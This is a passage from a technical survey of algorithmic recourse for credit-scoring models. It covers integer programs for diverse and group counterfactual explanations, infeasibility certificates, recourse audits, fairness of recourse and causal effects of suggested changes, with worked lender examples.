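On the FICO home-equity data, two similar refused applicants received nine and eight explanations. The first five on each list made at most three changes each and largely involved the same features for both people. The last explanations changed 11 and 13 features. By then the rules had banned most of the effective changes, so the program had to combine many weak ones. One of the 13 changes raised the age of the applicant's oldest account from 88 months to 803, or almost 67 years. Russell considers the later explanations unsuitable for consumers and recommends cutting the list short.

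### Choosing all the options at once

Both procedures take the option with the smallest change first, then choose from what is left. If the lender wants two options that have no feature in common, this leads to the pair that Russell's rules produced, with a total change of 6.83. Another pair has a total change of 6.50: the applicant could either cut utilisation by 30 points and have one fewer inquiry, or earn $20,000 more and open a savings account. A program is sure to find this pair only if it chooses both options together.

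Navas-Palencia does this for scorecards. The program contains K copies of the variables, one for each option, and minimises the total over all of them. Let t_ki be 1 if option k changes feature i. For two options k and l, let e_i be 1 if exactly one of them changes feature i, a relation that logicians call "exclusive or" (XOR). In symbols, e_i = |t_ki − t_li|, which is not linear, but four linear inequalities have the same effect:

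e_i ≤ t_ki + t_li and e_i ≤ 2 − t_ki − t_li

e_i ≥ t_ki − t_li and e_i ≥ t_li − t_ki

The first inequality forces e_i to 0 if neither option changes feature i, the second forces it to 0 if both do, and one of the last two forces it to 1 if only one does. The program then requires e₁ + e₂ + … ≥ 1 for every pair of options, so no two options change the same set of features. A similar constraint stops two options from moving a feature to the same bin.

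The second constraint is weak on its own. Navas-Palencia used it to find three options, with up to two changes each, for the refused FICO applicant described earlier. All three raised the share of accounts never paid late, to different levels, so an applicant who couldn't raise it had no usable option. One option combined a share of at least 97.5% with having one heavily used account instead of two, although the higher share alone would have been enough.

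Requiring different sets of features gives more real choice but takes longer. On census data with eight features, finding three options took between 0.6 and 3.9 seconds, and finding five took between 5.1 and 21.3 seconds. With both constraints in force, some requests were impossible, such as three options with at most two changes each, or five options with at most four. The solver proved this in under a second each time. Such a result means only that there aren't enough sufficiently different ways to flip the decision, and the person may still have at least one. Navas-Palencia's alternative rewards variety in the objective instead of requiring it.

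The one-at-a-time procedure of Ustun and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it returns a shorter list when it runs out of options. If the options only have to change different sets of features, its list also has the lowest possible total cost, since it finds the lowest-cost action for each set and takes the sets in order of cost. Joint search is therefore worth the extra time only when the options must differ in stricter ways. Even then, a low total may be the wrong aim, because an applicant needs only one option and the lower-total pair above leaves out the applicant's lowest-cost plan.

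### Variety and plausibility

Options that differ more from one another may also look less like real borrowers. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, tested this on two credit datasets. They ran the integer program of Němeček and colleagues with and without its preference for profiles that are likely given the data, and requested up to ten options per person from each version.

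They also tested their own method, which draws random profiles from a statistical model of people with good outcomes and favours those close to the applicant. It discards any profile that breaks the rules or fails to flip the decision, then keeps a few representative ones. In the table, improbability is the average negative logarithm of a profile's likelihood, so lower values mean more typical profiles.

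| | German Credit: distinct sets of features / options | German Credit: improbability | Give Me Some Credit: distinct sets of features / options | Give Me Some Credit: improbability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program, preferring likely profiles | 1.2 / 10 | 22.4 | 1.0 / 10 | 10.9 |
| Integer program, no such preference | 7.7 / 10 | 33.0 | 8.6 / 10 | 18.8 |
| Random sampling | 3.4 / 3.5 | 19.5 | 1.8 / 2.7 | 9.7 |

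With the preference for likely profiles, the program's ten options were nearly always versions of the same plan. Without it, the options varied much more, but on German Credit a typical profile was about 40,000 times less likely. Sampling gave more plausible profiles than either version of the program, with moderate variety, so the trade-off between plausibility and variety is less severe than it appears from the two integer programs alone.

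However, the comparison is biased towards sampling, because Sabu and colleagues measured plausibility with the same statistical model that their method samples from. Sampling also can't prove that an option requires the smallest change or that no option exists. A lender that needs such proofs could keep the preference for likely profiles and forbid each combination of features after using it, which would at least prevent ten options that all change the same features.

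### Shared features for a group

A lender or auditor may have the opposite problem. With thousands of separate explanations, it is hard to see what generally stands between refused applicants and approval. Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2023), in *Generating Collective Counterfactual Explanations in Score-Based Classification via Mathematical Optimization*, give each applicant a separate explanation but discourage the group as a whole from using many features. Their program minimises

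(sum of everyone's squared changes) + λ_ind × (number of features changed, counted for each person) + λ_glob × (number of features that at least one person changes)

while requiring every applicant to reach the cut-off. A binary variable ξ_ij is 1 if applicant i changes feature j, and another, ξ*_j, is 1 if anyone does. The constraint ξ*_j ≥ ξ_ij for every applicant connects the two. After one person has changed a feature, others can change it without adding to the last term. If λ_glob is zero and no other rule links the applicants, the problem splits into a separate program for each person.

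Suppose the invented lender also refuses a 65-year-old with a fixed pension of $30,000, no card balance, no savings account and seven recent inquiries. This applicant's score is 1.2, so one fewer inquiry is enough for approval, at a cost of 1.0. With separate explanations, the two applicants change utilisation, income and inquiries, three features in total. If the lender allows only two features for the group, the best choice is utilisation and inquiries. The advice to the pensioner stays the same, but the first applicant's cost rises from 1.867 to 2.2.

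Carrizosa and colleagues tested the method on credit card customers in Taiwan. Separate explanations for ten refused customers under a logistic regression changed four different features in total. With a penalty for each feature used across the group, the explanations changed only two, the number of months overdue and the most recent payment, and the paper reports that both would have to fall. A smaller payment is strange advice, and Ustun and colleagues computed a flipset from the same source of data in which the payment rises instead. A short list of features can therefore make a model easier to inspect but still be poor guidance for customers.

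The program can also leave out a chosen share of the group, so that a few extreme cases don't determine everyone's explanation. When it left out 5% of the refused credit card customers, it excluded 144 people under each of two very different values of λ_glob, and 113 of them were excluded both times. On a smaller dataset about students, only two of the 13 excluded people were the same. Whether someone counts as an outlier can therefore depend on the choice of λ_glob as well as on their own data.

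### Shared profiles and column generation

Applicants can also share an entire approved profile. *Mathematical Optimization Modelling for Group Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), by the same three researchers, compares this to deciding where to build warehouses. The applicants are the customers, the profiles are the warehouses, and the distance from an applicant to a profile is the cost of transport. The modeller chooses the number of profiles in advance.

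Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe (2024), in *One-for-many Counterfactual Explanations by Column Generation*, instead look for the smallest number of profiles that can serve everyone. The applicants who share a profile may change at most T features between them. If someone could list every approved profile and the applicants it suits, the problem would be short to write down. Let g_ik be 1 if profile k can serve applicant i, and let y_k be 1 if the lender uses profile k:

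minimise y₁ + y₂ + …

subject to: the sum of g_ik y_k over all profiles k ≥ 1 for every applicant i

and every y_k is 0 or 1

The complete list is far too long. Column generation starts with a short list, such as one profile per applicant, and adds profiles (the "columns" of the program) only when they might help. It works as follows:

1. Solve the program for the current list, allowing fractions of a profile. The solution also gives each applicant a price, which measures how much their requirement adds to the total.
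2. Use a second integer program to search for an approved profile that serves applicants whose prices add up to more than 1. Using a profile adds 1 to the total, so such a profile may be worth having.
3. Add it to the list and return to step 1. If no such profile exists, nothing outside the list can improve the fractional solution.
4. Solve the program for the final list with whole numbers.

Suppose there are three applicants, and any two of them could share a profile. The search starts with a separate profile for each, which gives each applicant a dual value of 1. A profile that serves two of them is worth the sum of their dual values, 2. This is more than the 1 that a profile adds to the total, so the search includes it, and it finds the other two shared profiles the same way. The best fractional solution then uses half of each shared profile, for a total of 1.5, and each applicant's dual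 value falls to 0.5. A profile for all three would be worth 1.5, but the search proves that none exists. The total therefore can't be below 1.5, so at least two whole profiles are needed, and any two of the shared ones serve all three applicants.

When the whole-number answer is larger than the fractional one rounded up, proving that it is the smallest may take further branching, which Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe did not implement. Even so, 94.1% of the runs that finished within an hour came with a proof. For a logistic regression on the German credit data, which has 20 features, they found these numbers of profiles:

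| Refused applicants | Up to 5 features changed | Up to 10 | Up to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| 50 | 38 | 15 | 6 |
| 100 | 90 | 58 | 11 |

All three searches for 100 applicants reached the one-hour limit, as did two of those for 50, so fewer profiles than they found might be enough. A single program that chose all the profiles at once did much worse. With 100 applicants and up to 15 changes, its solution after an hour still used 91 profiles.

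Column generation clearly works better as a method, but the results are less encouraging for applicants. When at most five features can change, almost no applicants can share a profile, because everyone using it must already match it on the other 15. Covering 100 people with eleven profiles requires letting each subgroup change up to 15 of its 20 features, which is hardly usable advice. The objective also counts only the number of profiles, so the program may assign someone a distant profile when a closer one exists.

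### What applicants gain and lose by sharing

With a linear model, one action can work for applicants with different profiles, because the same changes add the same amount to everyone's score. An action that closes the largest gap in the group therefore works for every member who is able to take it, but those nearer the cut-off do more than they need to. For example, someone with a gap of 0.5 could win approval by cutting utilisation by 20 points, at a cost of 0.8. Following the first applicant's lowest-cost plan instead would raise that cost to 1.867.

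In return, a shared explanation gives applicants more consistent treatment. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) argues that people with similar data should receive similar options, and that different protected groups should have comparable choices. Separate searches don't guarantee this, because a small difference in data can change the ranking of two plans that require almost the same amount of change. A shared explanation also lets applicants compare their advice. But it can't easily account for an applicant's pay freeze or fixed pension, which was the reason for offering several options.

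*Collective Counterfactual Explanations* points out that many people making similar changes at once can leave others worse off, and it adds a penalty for this to the search. Such effects are more likely if a lender sends thousands of applicants the same recommendation than if it spreads them over several options.

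## What if no permitted change leads to approval?

Suppose the invented lender's model had one more feature, a flag for anyone who has ever defaulted on a loan, with a weight of −3. If the applicant has defaulted, the score drops from 0.1 to −2.9 and the gap grows from 1.286 to 4.286. The flag is immutable because the applicant can't undo a past default. Permitted changes to the other features raise the score by at most 3.4, so none of the 160 permitted actions leads to approval.

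When each feature can change independently of the others, an applicant has recourse if and only if the largest permitted gains add up to at least the gap. If they add up to less, a solver will find the program infeasible, and its proof of this is called a certificate of infeasibility.

### What a certificate proves

For a linear program, the certificate is a short list of numbers that anyone can check without trusting the solver. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, rely on a classical result called Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then some way of multiplying them by non-negative numbers and adding them up gives an impossible statement. Writing g for the gain from each feature, the applicant's conditions are:

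g_income ≤ 0.8, g_utilisation ≤ 0.9, g_inquiries ≤ 1.2, g_savings ≤ 0.5

−(g_income + g_utilisation + g_inquiries + g_savings) ≤ −4.286

Adding all five inequalities cancels every g and leaves 0 ≤ −0.886. The multipliers, here all equal to 1, are the certificate.

The lemma covers only continuous variables. If the relaxed program is infeasible, as it is here, the whole-number program is too. If the relaxed program has a solution but the whole-number program has none, the solver must keep splitting the problem until the relaxed version of every part is infeasible, and the full proof needs a set of multipliers for each part.

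The applicant could gain approval under a different cut-off or action set. Their best reachable score is 0.5, a repayment probability of 0.62, which would be enough for a lender that required only 0.6. If the action set had no limit on income, a raise of $107,150 would reach the current cut-off. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits for audits, so that nobody appears to lack recourse only because the modeller underestimated how much a feature can change. The cost function then assigns high values to drastic changes.

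A certificate that no permitted change leads to approval is also more convincing when the limits on changes are loose. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) suggest using only constraints that hold for everybody, such as that nobody gets younger. Real applicants face further limits, so if no action allowed under these constraints works, no action open to them will work either. But if some allowed action does work, a particular applicant may still be unable to take it. This kind of audit can therefore flag a harmful model but can't certify that a model is safe.

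When a heuristic search finds no permitted change that leads to approval, one may still exist. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, the heuristic tool from the earlier comparisons, on people whom a logistic regression had refused. On the FICO home-equity data, it returned nothing for 42.4% of them. An exhaustive check showed that about half of these people, 21.0% of all those refused, could have been approved through a permitted change. The share that DiCE missed was smaller on two other credit datasets, at 0.9% and 4.7%, but a lender who sees only the empty result can't tell whether the search missed a change or none exists.

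### When does everyone have recourse?

Ustun and colleagues prove that a linear model gives everyone recourse if it approves at least one profile and people can change every feature, whatever its starting value. Any refused applicant could then copy an approved profile. A feature that can only rise, such as education, does not meet this condition and may prevent the copying.

If features have no limits, changing a single feature is enough to reach approval, provided that it has a non-zero weight and can move in the direction that raises the score. This guarantee has little practical use, because the required change can be as unrealistic as the raise of $107,150.

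When features have limits, an immutable feature can leave people with no way to get approved, even if the model is as accurate as possible. Kothari and colleagues give an example with 150 past borrowers and two yes-or-no features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can only change from no to yes. Most borrowers repaid in every group except the one with two yeses, where 27 defaulted and 15 repaid. The most accurate model refuses all 42, and none of them can leave the group. A lender observes repayment only on loans it makes, so people like the 15 who repaid can't produce the data that would correct the model.

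A coarse grid still shows correctly whether approval is possible if it includes both end points of each feature's range. A linear score is highest at one end of any range, so the grid and the full range have the same maximum. If the grid for utilisation stopped at a cut of 20 points when 30 were possible, the invented applicant's largest total gain would appear to be 3.1 instead of 3.4, and someone with a gap of 3.2 would be wrongly told that no permitted change leads to approval. The maximums are guaranteed to match only when the features can change independently, because when rules link them, the best combination may lie between the end points.

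### Auditing a whole model

Ustun and colleagues audited several credit models by solving the program for every refused person, with the maximum percentile shift as the cost.

Their first audit used data on 30,000 credit card customers. They assumed that people could change their education, spending and payments, but not their age, marital status or record of overdue payments. They trained nine logistic regressions that differed only in the strength of an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and pushes some of them to zero. The penalty hardly affected the error rate on new data. With a weak penalty, everyone had recourse. A stronger one removed changeable features from the model, and some people lost recourse. Among those who still had it, the median size of the required change rose from 20 percentiles to 39.

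A lender who chose the model with the lowest error could have left some people with no permitted change that leads to approval, even though everyone had such a change under models that were almost as accurate. Ustun and colleagues repeated the audit with different action sets and traced the problem to a flag that marks anyone who has ever defaulted, like the one in the invented model. They suggest replacing it with a flag for a recent default, which lapses with time.

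The second audit used Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Young adults often have too little credit history to qualify for loans, so they are scarce in lenders' training data. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 people and, to imitate this scarcity, trained another without the 14,380 of them who were under 35. They set both cut-offs to approve 10% of people so that neither model was stricter overall.

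| | Trained on all ages | Trained without under-35s |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost for young adults | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Weight of one year of age | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| Weight of one payment 30–59 days late | −0.508 | −0.342 |
| Years of age that offset one such late payment | 13.3 | 7.0 |

The last row, calculated from the two weights, suggests why the required change grew so much. The second model gives more weight to age and less to payment behaviour, so a young person's payment behaviour has to improve more to offset their age. A routine accuracy check would not have revealed this, because the second model had a higher AUC in cross-validation on its own training sample (0.710, compared with 0.693 for the first).

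The first model's weights also explain why the 28-year-old's flipset included the odd advice to be 60 to 89 days late with a payment. Each such late payment raised the score by 0.85, as much as 22 extra years of age. This is probably because the data contain three overlapping counts of late payments, and a regression can easily give one of several overlapping features a weight with the wrong sign. The audit counts this advice as recourse, so it understates the difficulty of recourse for anyone whose easiest route was to pay late. A rule that the number of late payments can't increase would remove the advice but wouldn't correct the weight.

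### Features that constrain one another

Adding up the largest gains can give the wrong answer when one change limits another. Suppose the default flag had a weight of −1.9, which makes the applicant's gap 3.186. The largest gains add up to 3.4, which is more than the gap. Suppose also that any bank that opens a savings account first checks the customer's credit file, which leaves at least one inquiry on it. An applicant who opens an account can then clear only two inquiries and gains at most 3.0. Without the account, the maximum gain is 2.9, so the lender refuses in both cases.

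The sum is still an upper limit. If it falls short of the gap, no rule linking the features can help. If it covers the gap, the combinations still have to be checked, which the grid program does with one more constraint that forbids choosing both "three fewer inquiries" and "open a savings account".

Kothari and colleagues propose a method that also works for models too complicated to write into a program. They list every profile that a person can reach, which they call the reachable set, and run the model on each one. If it approves any of them, the person has recourse. If it refuses them all, the person has none. The listing works as follows:

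1. Start with the person's present profile.
2. Use an integer program to find the smallest permitted action that isn't on the list yet, and add the resulting profile.
3. Add a constraint that every later action must differ from this one by some minimum amount.
4. Repeat until the program is infeasible, which proves that the list is complete.

The lists grow quickly, so the method first splits the features into groups that no rule connects. For the invented applicant, income has five options, utilisation has four, and inquiries and savings, which are now linked, have seven valid combinations. The method has to find only these 16 entries, and combining them gives all 140 reachable profiles. One approved profile is enough to prove that someone has recourse, even if the list is incomplete, so a lender can start with short lists and complete only those without an approved profile. The lender can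 then use the same lists to test any number of models.

Sometimes we can show that an applicant has recourse without even running the model. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 borrowers who repaid, and the applicant could reach the profiles of 80 of them. A model that wrongly refuses fewer than 80 of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those 80 profiles, so the applicant has a way to be approved. This works only if the data contain more repaying borrowers within the applicant's reach than the model wrongly refuses.

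Using complete lists as the correct answer, Kothari and colleagues checked the advice of two other methods for people refused by a logistic regression:

| Share of refused people | FICO home-equity | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have no recourse | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Get impossible advice from the software of Ustun and colleagues | 41.1% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Get impossible advice from DiCE | 34.4% | 16.6% | 34.6% |

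The first method does badly here because in the test it had only rules about single features. The data represent income, for example, by separate columns for at least $3,000, $5,000 and $10,000 a month. These columns need the same kind of linking rule as levels of education. Integer programming can express all of these rules, so the fault is in the constraints used in the test.

Leaving out rules about which changes are possible also makes the program undercount the people who have no recourse. On the FICO data, when the rules covered only which features were fixed and which values were valid, the program found an action for 99.9% of refused people, but 95.5% of refused people got an impossible one. When the rules also specified that some features can move in only one direction, it found no action for 14.1% of refused people, while 22.2% actually had no recourse.

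Even that figure depends on the action set. Kothari and colleagues describe their constraints as indisputable, but for German Credit they treat the size and length of the loan as fixed. Refused applicants can usually ask for less money, and in the flipsets that Ustun and colleagues computed from the same data source, every option includes a smaller loan. Some of the 7.4% might therefore have recourse. When people disagree about a constraint, Kothari and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with only the constraints that everyone accepts. Anyone who has no recourse under those constraints would also have none under stricter ones.

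The share of refused people without recourse also depends on the type of model. On the FICO data, a random forest and a boosted-tree model ranked borrowers about equally well, but the forest left 31.3% of refused people without recourse and the boosted trees 22.3%. On Give Me Some Credit, the forest left only 0.2% without recourse, compared with 16.5% for the boosted trees, though it was less accurate. Since neither type did better on both datasets, each model needs its own audit.

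### Applicants who are not in the data

These audits examine people in a dataset, and the next applicant may differ from all of them. Lawless and colleagues instead look for regions in which nobody has recourse. Each region is a "box", defined by a lowest and highest value for each feature.

Suppose every applicant to the invented lender can make at most the changes open to the first applicant: earn $20,000 more, cut utilisation by 30 points, clear their inquiries and open a savings account. With a weight of −3 on the default flag, applicants have no recourse if they have defaulted, are 30 or younger, earn $62,000 or less and use at least 80% of their card limits. The best-placed person in this group could reach a score of 1.38, just under the cut-off of 1.386. A manager can use this description to judge whether the lender means to exclude such people indefinitely.

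To find the largest box, the program has to choose the box's limits together with the Farkas multipliers that prove nobody inside has recourse. It multiplies the limits by the multipliers, so it is quadratic instead of linear. It also needs a separate proof for each combination of values of the whole-number variables. The number of combinations could be enormous, but Lawless and colleagues prove that allowing most of these variables to take fractional values doesn't change the result. For the datasets and constraints in the study by Kothari and colleagues, at most four combinations remained, and the method runs in seconds.

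The method needs only the model and a range for each feature, so an outside auditor could use it without seeing any customer's records. But a box may contain combinations of values that no real applicant has, and its size doesn't measure how many people are affected.

### Which single changes would be enough?

A lender may want to tell applicants which features are worth working on, without listing exact changes. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose scoring each feature by the share of its permitted changes that would flip the decision without changes to other features. In their example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because finding one always leads to approval, and age scores 0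 because the applicant can't change it.

These scores can differ sharply from a ranking by importance. If the invented lender required a probability of 0.75, the original applicant, who has never defaulted, would have a gap of 0.999. Clearing all three inquiries would be enough, but clearing one or two would not, so inquiries would score 1/3. Every other feature would score 0, including card utilisation, which lowers the applicant's score the most. Cheon and colleagues call such cases "reasons without recourse". In one of their examples from Give Me Some Credit, SHAP, a popular importance method, picked out four features that could not have changed the decision and left out two that could have, income and the number of credit lines.

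An applicant may still have recourse when every feature scores 0. At the lender's actual cut-off, no single change would get the original applicant approved, so every feature scores 0, but 118 combinations of changes would. Cheon and colleagues point out that someone has to distinguish such cases from those in which the applicant has no recourse. For a linear model, the mixed-integer program does this directly.

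The scores also depend heavily on the limits. If the applicant's income can rise by at most $20,000, income scores 0. If the action set allows raises of up to $1 million in steps of $5,000, 194 of the 200 possible raises are large enough, and income scores 0.97. Loose limits are a cautious choice when proving that someone has no recourse, but in these scores they make a nearly hopeless option look like the best one.

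### Training a model that leaves a way to approval

Lenders can also take recourse into account when they fit the model. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, add a second term to the usual training objective:

average of [ loss(f(x), actual outcome) + λ × min over permitted a of loss(f(x + a), approval) ]

The first loss is large when the model predicts a person's outcome badly. The second, weighted by λ, is large when the model would still reject the person after the most helpful permitted change. During training, the method approximates the model as linear, so it can find that change by solving a small linear program. After training, it uses separate data to choose a cut-off at which, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of people are either approved or have recourse.

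Ross and colleagues tested this on neural networks and report large gains in recourse without a noticeable loss of accuracy, but their figures are less favourable. On census data, with high income standing in for creditworthiness, the share of refused people for whom a search found recourse rose from 21% to 50%, while accuracy fell from 83.0% to 78.7%. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the share rose from 58% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 66.7% to 56.5%. The published rates imply that the new model gave a favourable prediction to about 97% of people in the COMPAS data, up from 72%, so it refused almost no one. On the census data, the approval rate stayed at about a third, so the gain in recourse there was real.

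A simpler method works for linear models. If the lender fixes the sign of each weight in advance, the best score a person can reach through permitted changes is a linear function of the weights. The lender can then fit the model while requiring this score to pass the cut-off for every past applicant. This requirement would limit how strongly the model could penalise an old default.

### Do some groups have further to go?

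In their third audit, Ustun and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 1,000 German borrowers without using sex as an input. They compared men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk, and found that the difficulty of recourse still differed between them. They show the difference only in a chart and don't test whether chance could explain it. The model also used some information about sex indirectly, since it gave single people 0.39 extra points and the original dataset records sex and marital status in one combined field.

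Fang and colleagues studied a larger sample of 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. Women and men repaid at almost the same rate, 93.1% and 93.2%. Even when the model approved both groups equally often, the women it refused were further from approval on average than the men it refused. All of these people had received a mortgage, so "refused" means that the model classified them as likely to default.

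Fang and colleagues measure effort by a weighted straight-line distance, which for a logistic model is

effort = gap / √( w₁²/k₁ + w₂²/k₂ + … )

where k is the difficulty assigned to each feature, set so high for immutable features that they drop out. (Ustun and colleagues derive a bound on the average cost from a different formula. It leaves the immutable features out of the gap and divides by the square of this length, so the bound is unreliable.) The denominator is the same for everyone. With this measure, saying that refused women need more effort is therefore the same as saying that their average score is lower. Fang and colleagues accept that such a gap isn't unfair in itself, because it may reflect real differences in risk. They treat it as a reason to look for a model that narrows the gap at little cost.

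They found one by penalising the difference in average effort during training, which cut the difference by more than half with little effect on accuracy. A version that also counted the knock-on effects of one feature on another cut it by over 90%, but predicted less well and raised expected losses. Part of any such reduction could come from effort shrinking for everybody. However, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, which a common change of scale doesn't affect, also fell, from 0.126 to 0.066. The 0.126 figure had a standard deviation of 0.095 over the five runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

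Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested whether common methods for making predictions fairer also even out recourse. They computed 3,357 counterfactuals on five datasets, using three types of model and three heuristic searches. One of the fairness methods, reweighting, makes some past borrowers count more in training. With a logistic regression on Taiwanese credit card data, it raised women's approval rate among good borrowers from 73% to 91% of men's. But across all the datasets, the average extra distance disadvantaged groups had to cover rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121. With 20 features, that is an increase from about 15% to 24% of one feature's full range.

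Cavus and Yardimci recommend a different method, which duplicates or drops borrowers near the decision boundary and did better on some measures of recourse. But on the census data it overcorrected the predictions. With logistic regression, among people who actually had high incomes, women became 77% more likely than men to get the favourable prediction.

The study shows that fairer predictions don't guarantee fairer recourse, but it is weaker evidence about how large the differences are. It counts gaps against the disadvantaged group but records gaps in that group's favour as zero, so chance alone produces a positive average, especially with at most 50 people per group. The distances also depended on the search method. The least equal results came from a method that copies the nearest approved borrower in the data, which disadvantages people who resemble few approved borrowers. An exact solver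 would remove this source of inequality and leave only the inequality the model causes.

The searches also found a counterfactual for every person, which is unsurprising because the study describes only the protected characteristic as fixed. The study therefore couldn't detect whether one group more often has no recourse. Averages can also hide a lack of recourse. If two refused members of a group need changes of size 1 and 5, the average is 3. If the lender then adds an immutable feature that leaves the second person with no recourse, the average among those who still have recourse falls to 1, and the group appears better off.

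## Can the applicant make the change, and would it make them more likely to repay?

When a solver returns an action, it proves only that the lender's formula would approve the altered data. The suggested profile may be very rare, changing one feature may change others, and raising a borrower's score may not make them more likely to repay. Data about other borrowers can help identify rare profiles, but predicting side effects and repayment also requires knowledge of cause and effect.

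### Is the suggested profile plausible?

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, call a profile plausible if it is believable and an action feasible if the person can carry it out. The weighted L1 distance does not measure plausibility because it adds up the changes one feature at a time. If people who earn more usually use less of their card limits, a raise with a fall in utilisation leads to a common profile and the same raise with an equal rise in utilisation leads to a rare one, but the L1 distance is the same for both.

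Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *DACE*, use the Mahalanobis distance instead, which takes correlations into account:

d(a) = √( aᵀ Σ⁻¹ a )

Here a is the action and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together in the data. For two features measured in standard deviations, with changes z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, the distance is the square root of (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

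The squares make this unsuitable for a linear program. DACE therefore finds a matrix U with UᵀU = Σ⁻¹. The Mahalanobis distance is the straight-line length of the vector Ua, and the linear version adds up the absolute entries of Ua. Suppose income and utilisation have a correlation of −0.6. One possible U gives the linear version |z₁ + 0.6z₂| / 0.8 + |z₂|, with these results:

| Change, in standard deviations | Straight-line | Mahalanobis | Linear version |
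|---|---|---|---|
| Income +1, utilisation −1 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| Income +1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Utilisation −1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Income +1, utilisation +1 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 3.00 |

Under the Mahalanobis distance, changing both features in the usual direction is a smaller change than changing either one alone. The linear version still penalizes the unusual combination, but it is only approximate. It also depends on the choice of U. For example, listing the two features in the opposite order would swap the 1.25 and the 1.75.

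Correlations alone don't rule out every odd profile, so DACE adds a penalty based on the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a profile is with how isolated its nearest neighbour in the data is. If the nearest past borrower is 2 units away, and that borrower is 0.5 units from their own nearest neighbour, the factor is 2 / 0.5, or 4. In the program, binary variables mark which past borrower is nearest, and constraints ensure that no other is nearer. The number of these constraints grows quickly with the sample size, and Nguyen Thanh and colleagues later worked on reducing it.

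*Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020), the same group's next paper, shows how the correlation-aware DACE cost changes the advice. For someone refused by a logistic regression trained on made-up loan data, the log-percentile cost led to a single change, 5 more units of income, while the DACE cost led to 4 more units, one more working hour a day and 3 more points of health. On real diabetes data, with a random forest, the log-percentile cost led to a 6.25-point cut in body mass index, while the DACE cost led to a 0.8-point cut along with lower glucose, insulin and skin thickness. The DACE cost gave less extreme profiles but required more changes.

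The correlation-aware cost also slows the solver, because each entry of Ua mixes several features. For a logistic regression on the FICO home-equity data, the solver took an average of 21.6 seconds per person with this cost, compared with 0.11 seconds with the log-percentile cost. Requiring plausibility can also make the changes much larger, as it did in Parmentier and Vidal's tests on tree ensembles.

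An applicant may be unable to reach a profile even if it is plausible. Many people earn $10,000 more than the invented applicant and use less of their card limits, but this doesn't show that the applicant can do the same. The covariance matrix describes differences between people, so we can't use it to tell whether a raise would lower this applicant's card balance or whether some people have both higher pay and lower balances for other reasons.

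### What else changes when one feature does?

Modellers can answer this kind of question with a structural causal model, which has one equation per feature. Each equation gives the feature's value as a function of its direct causes and a personal term for everything the data leave out. To predict the effect of an action, the modeller first works out the applicant's personal terms from their current data, then replaces the changed feature's equation with its new value and recalculates the features that depend on it. Researchers call such an action an intervention.

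Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera illustrate this with a lender that approves a loan if salary + 5 × bank balance is at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so the score is 200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people looking for a home save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + u

For this applicant, u is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. A raise now affects the score twice:

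| Salary | Balance if savings don't respond | Score | Balance if savings respond | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | $25,000 | 200,000 | $25,000 | 200,000 |
| $85,000 | $25,000 | 210,000 | $28,000 | 225,000 |
| $100,000 | $25,000 | 225,000 | $32,500 | 262,500 |

A $10,000 raise is enough, so an applicant told to earn $25,000 more would be aiming for two and a half times the necessary raise. Side effects can also keep a change from helping. In the paper's other example, farmers move a rice paddy uphill to reach the higher altitude given in a counterfactual. If each 100 metres lowers the temperature by 1°C, the colder air may cancel the benefit.

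Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, an applicant who changes only the listed features is guaranteed to reach the listed profile only if no other feature depends on the changed ones. The applicant could try to hold the dependent features constant, but this may be difficult or expensive, and the cost function doesn't account for it. They therefore search for the lowest-cost set of interventions that leads to approval once all its effects on other features are included.

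When the effects are linear, the mixed-integer program can include them by giving each feature a total weight. In the salary example, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 directly and 5 × 0.3 through savings, so its total weight is 2.5. Including these effects can change the advice considerably. Suppose that every extra $1,000 of income led the invented applicant to lower card utilisation by one point. The total weight of income would rise from 0.04 to 0.07, and a $20,000 raise alone would add 1.4 to the score, more than the gap of 1.286. When the features were treated as independent, no change to a single feature was enough. If an extra $1,000 instead raised utilisation by half a point, the plan to cut utilisation by 30 points and earn $10,000 more would add only 1.15, and the lender would refuse again.

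A certificate of infeasibility has the same weakness. The logical constraints discussed earlier can forbid a combination of changes, but they don't make one change produce another. If the program omits these causal effects, it can be infeasible even when the applicant has recourse.

The salary example also leaves out time. Someone who saves 30% of a $75,000 salary adds $22,500 to their balance each year, so they would reach $30,000 in less than three months without a raise. In the thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) proposes including time in the cost of an action, because actions take time to work, and warns that ignoring it can worsen inequality for disadvantaged groups.

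### Does the order matter?

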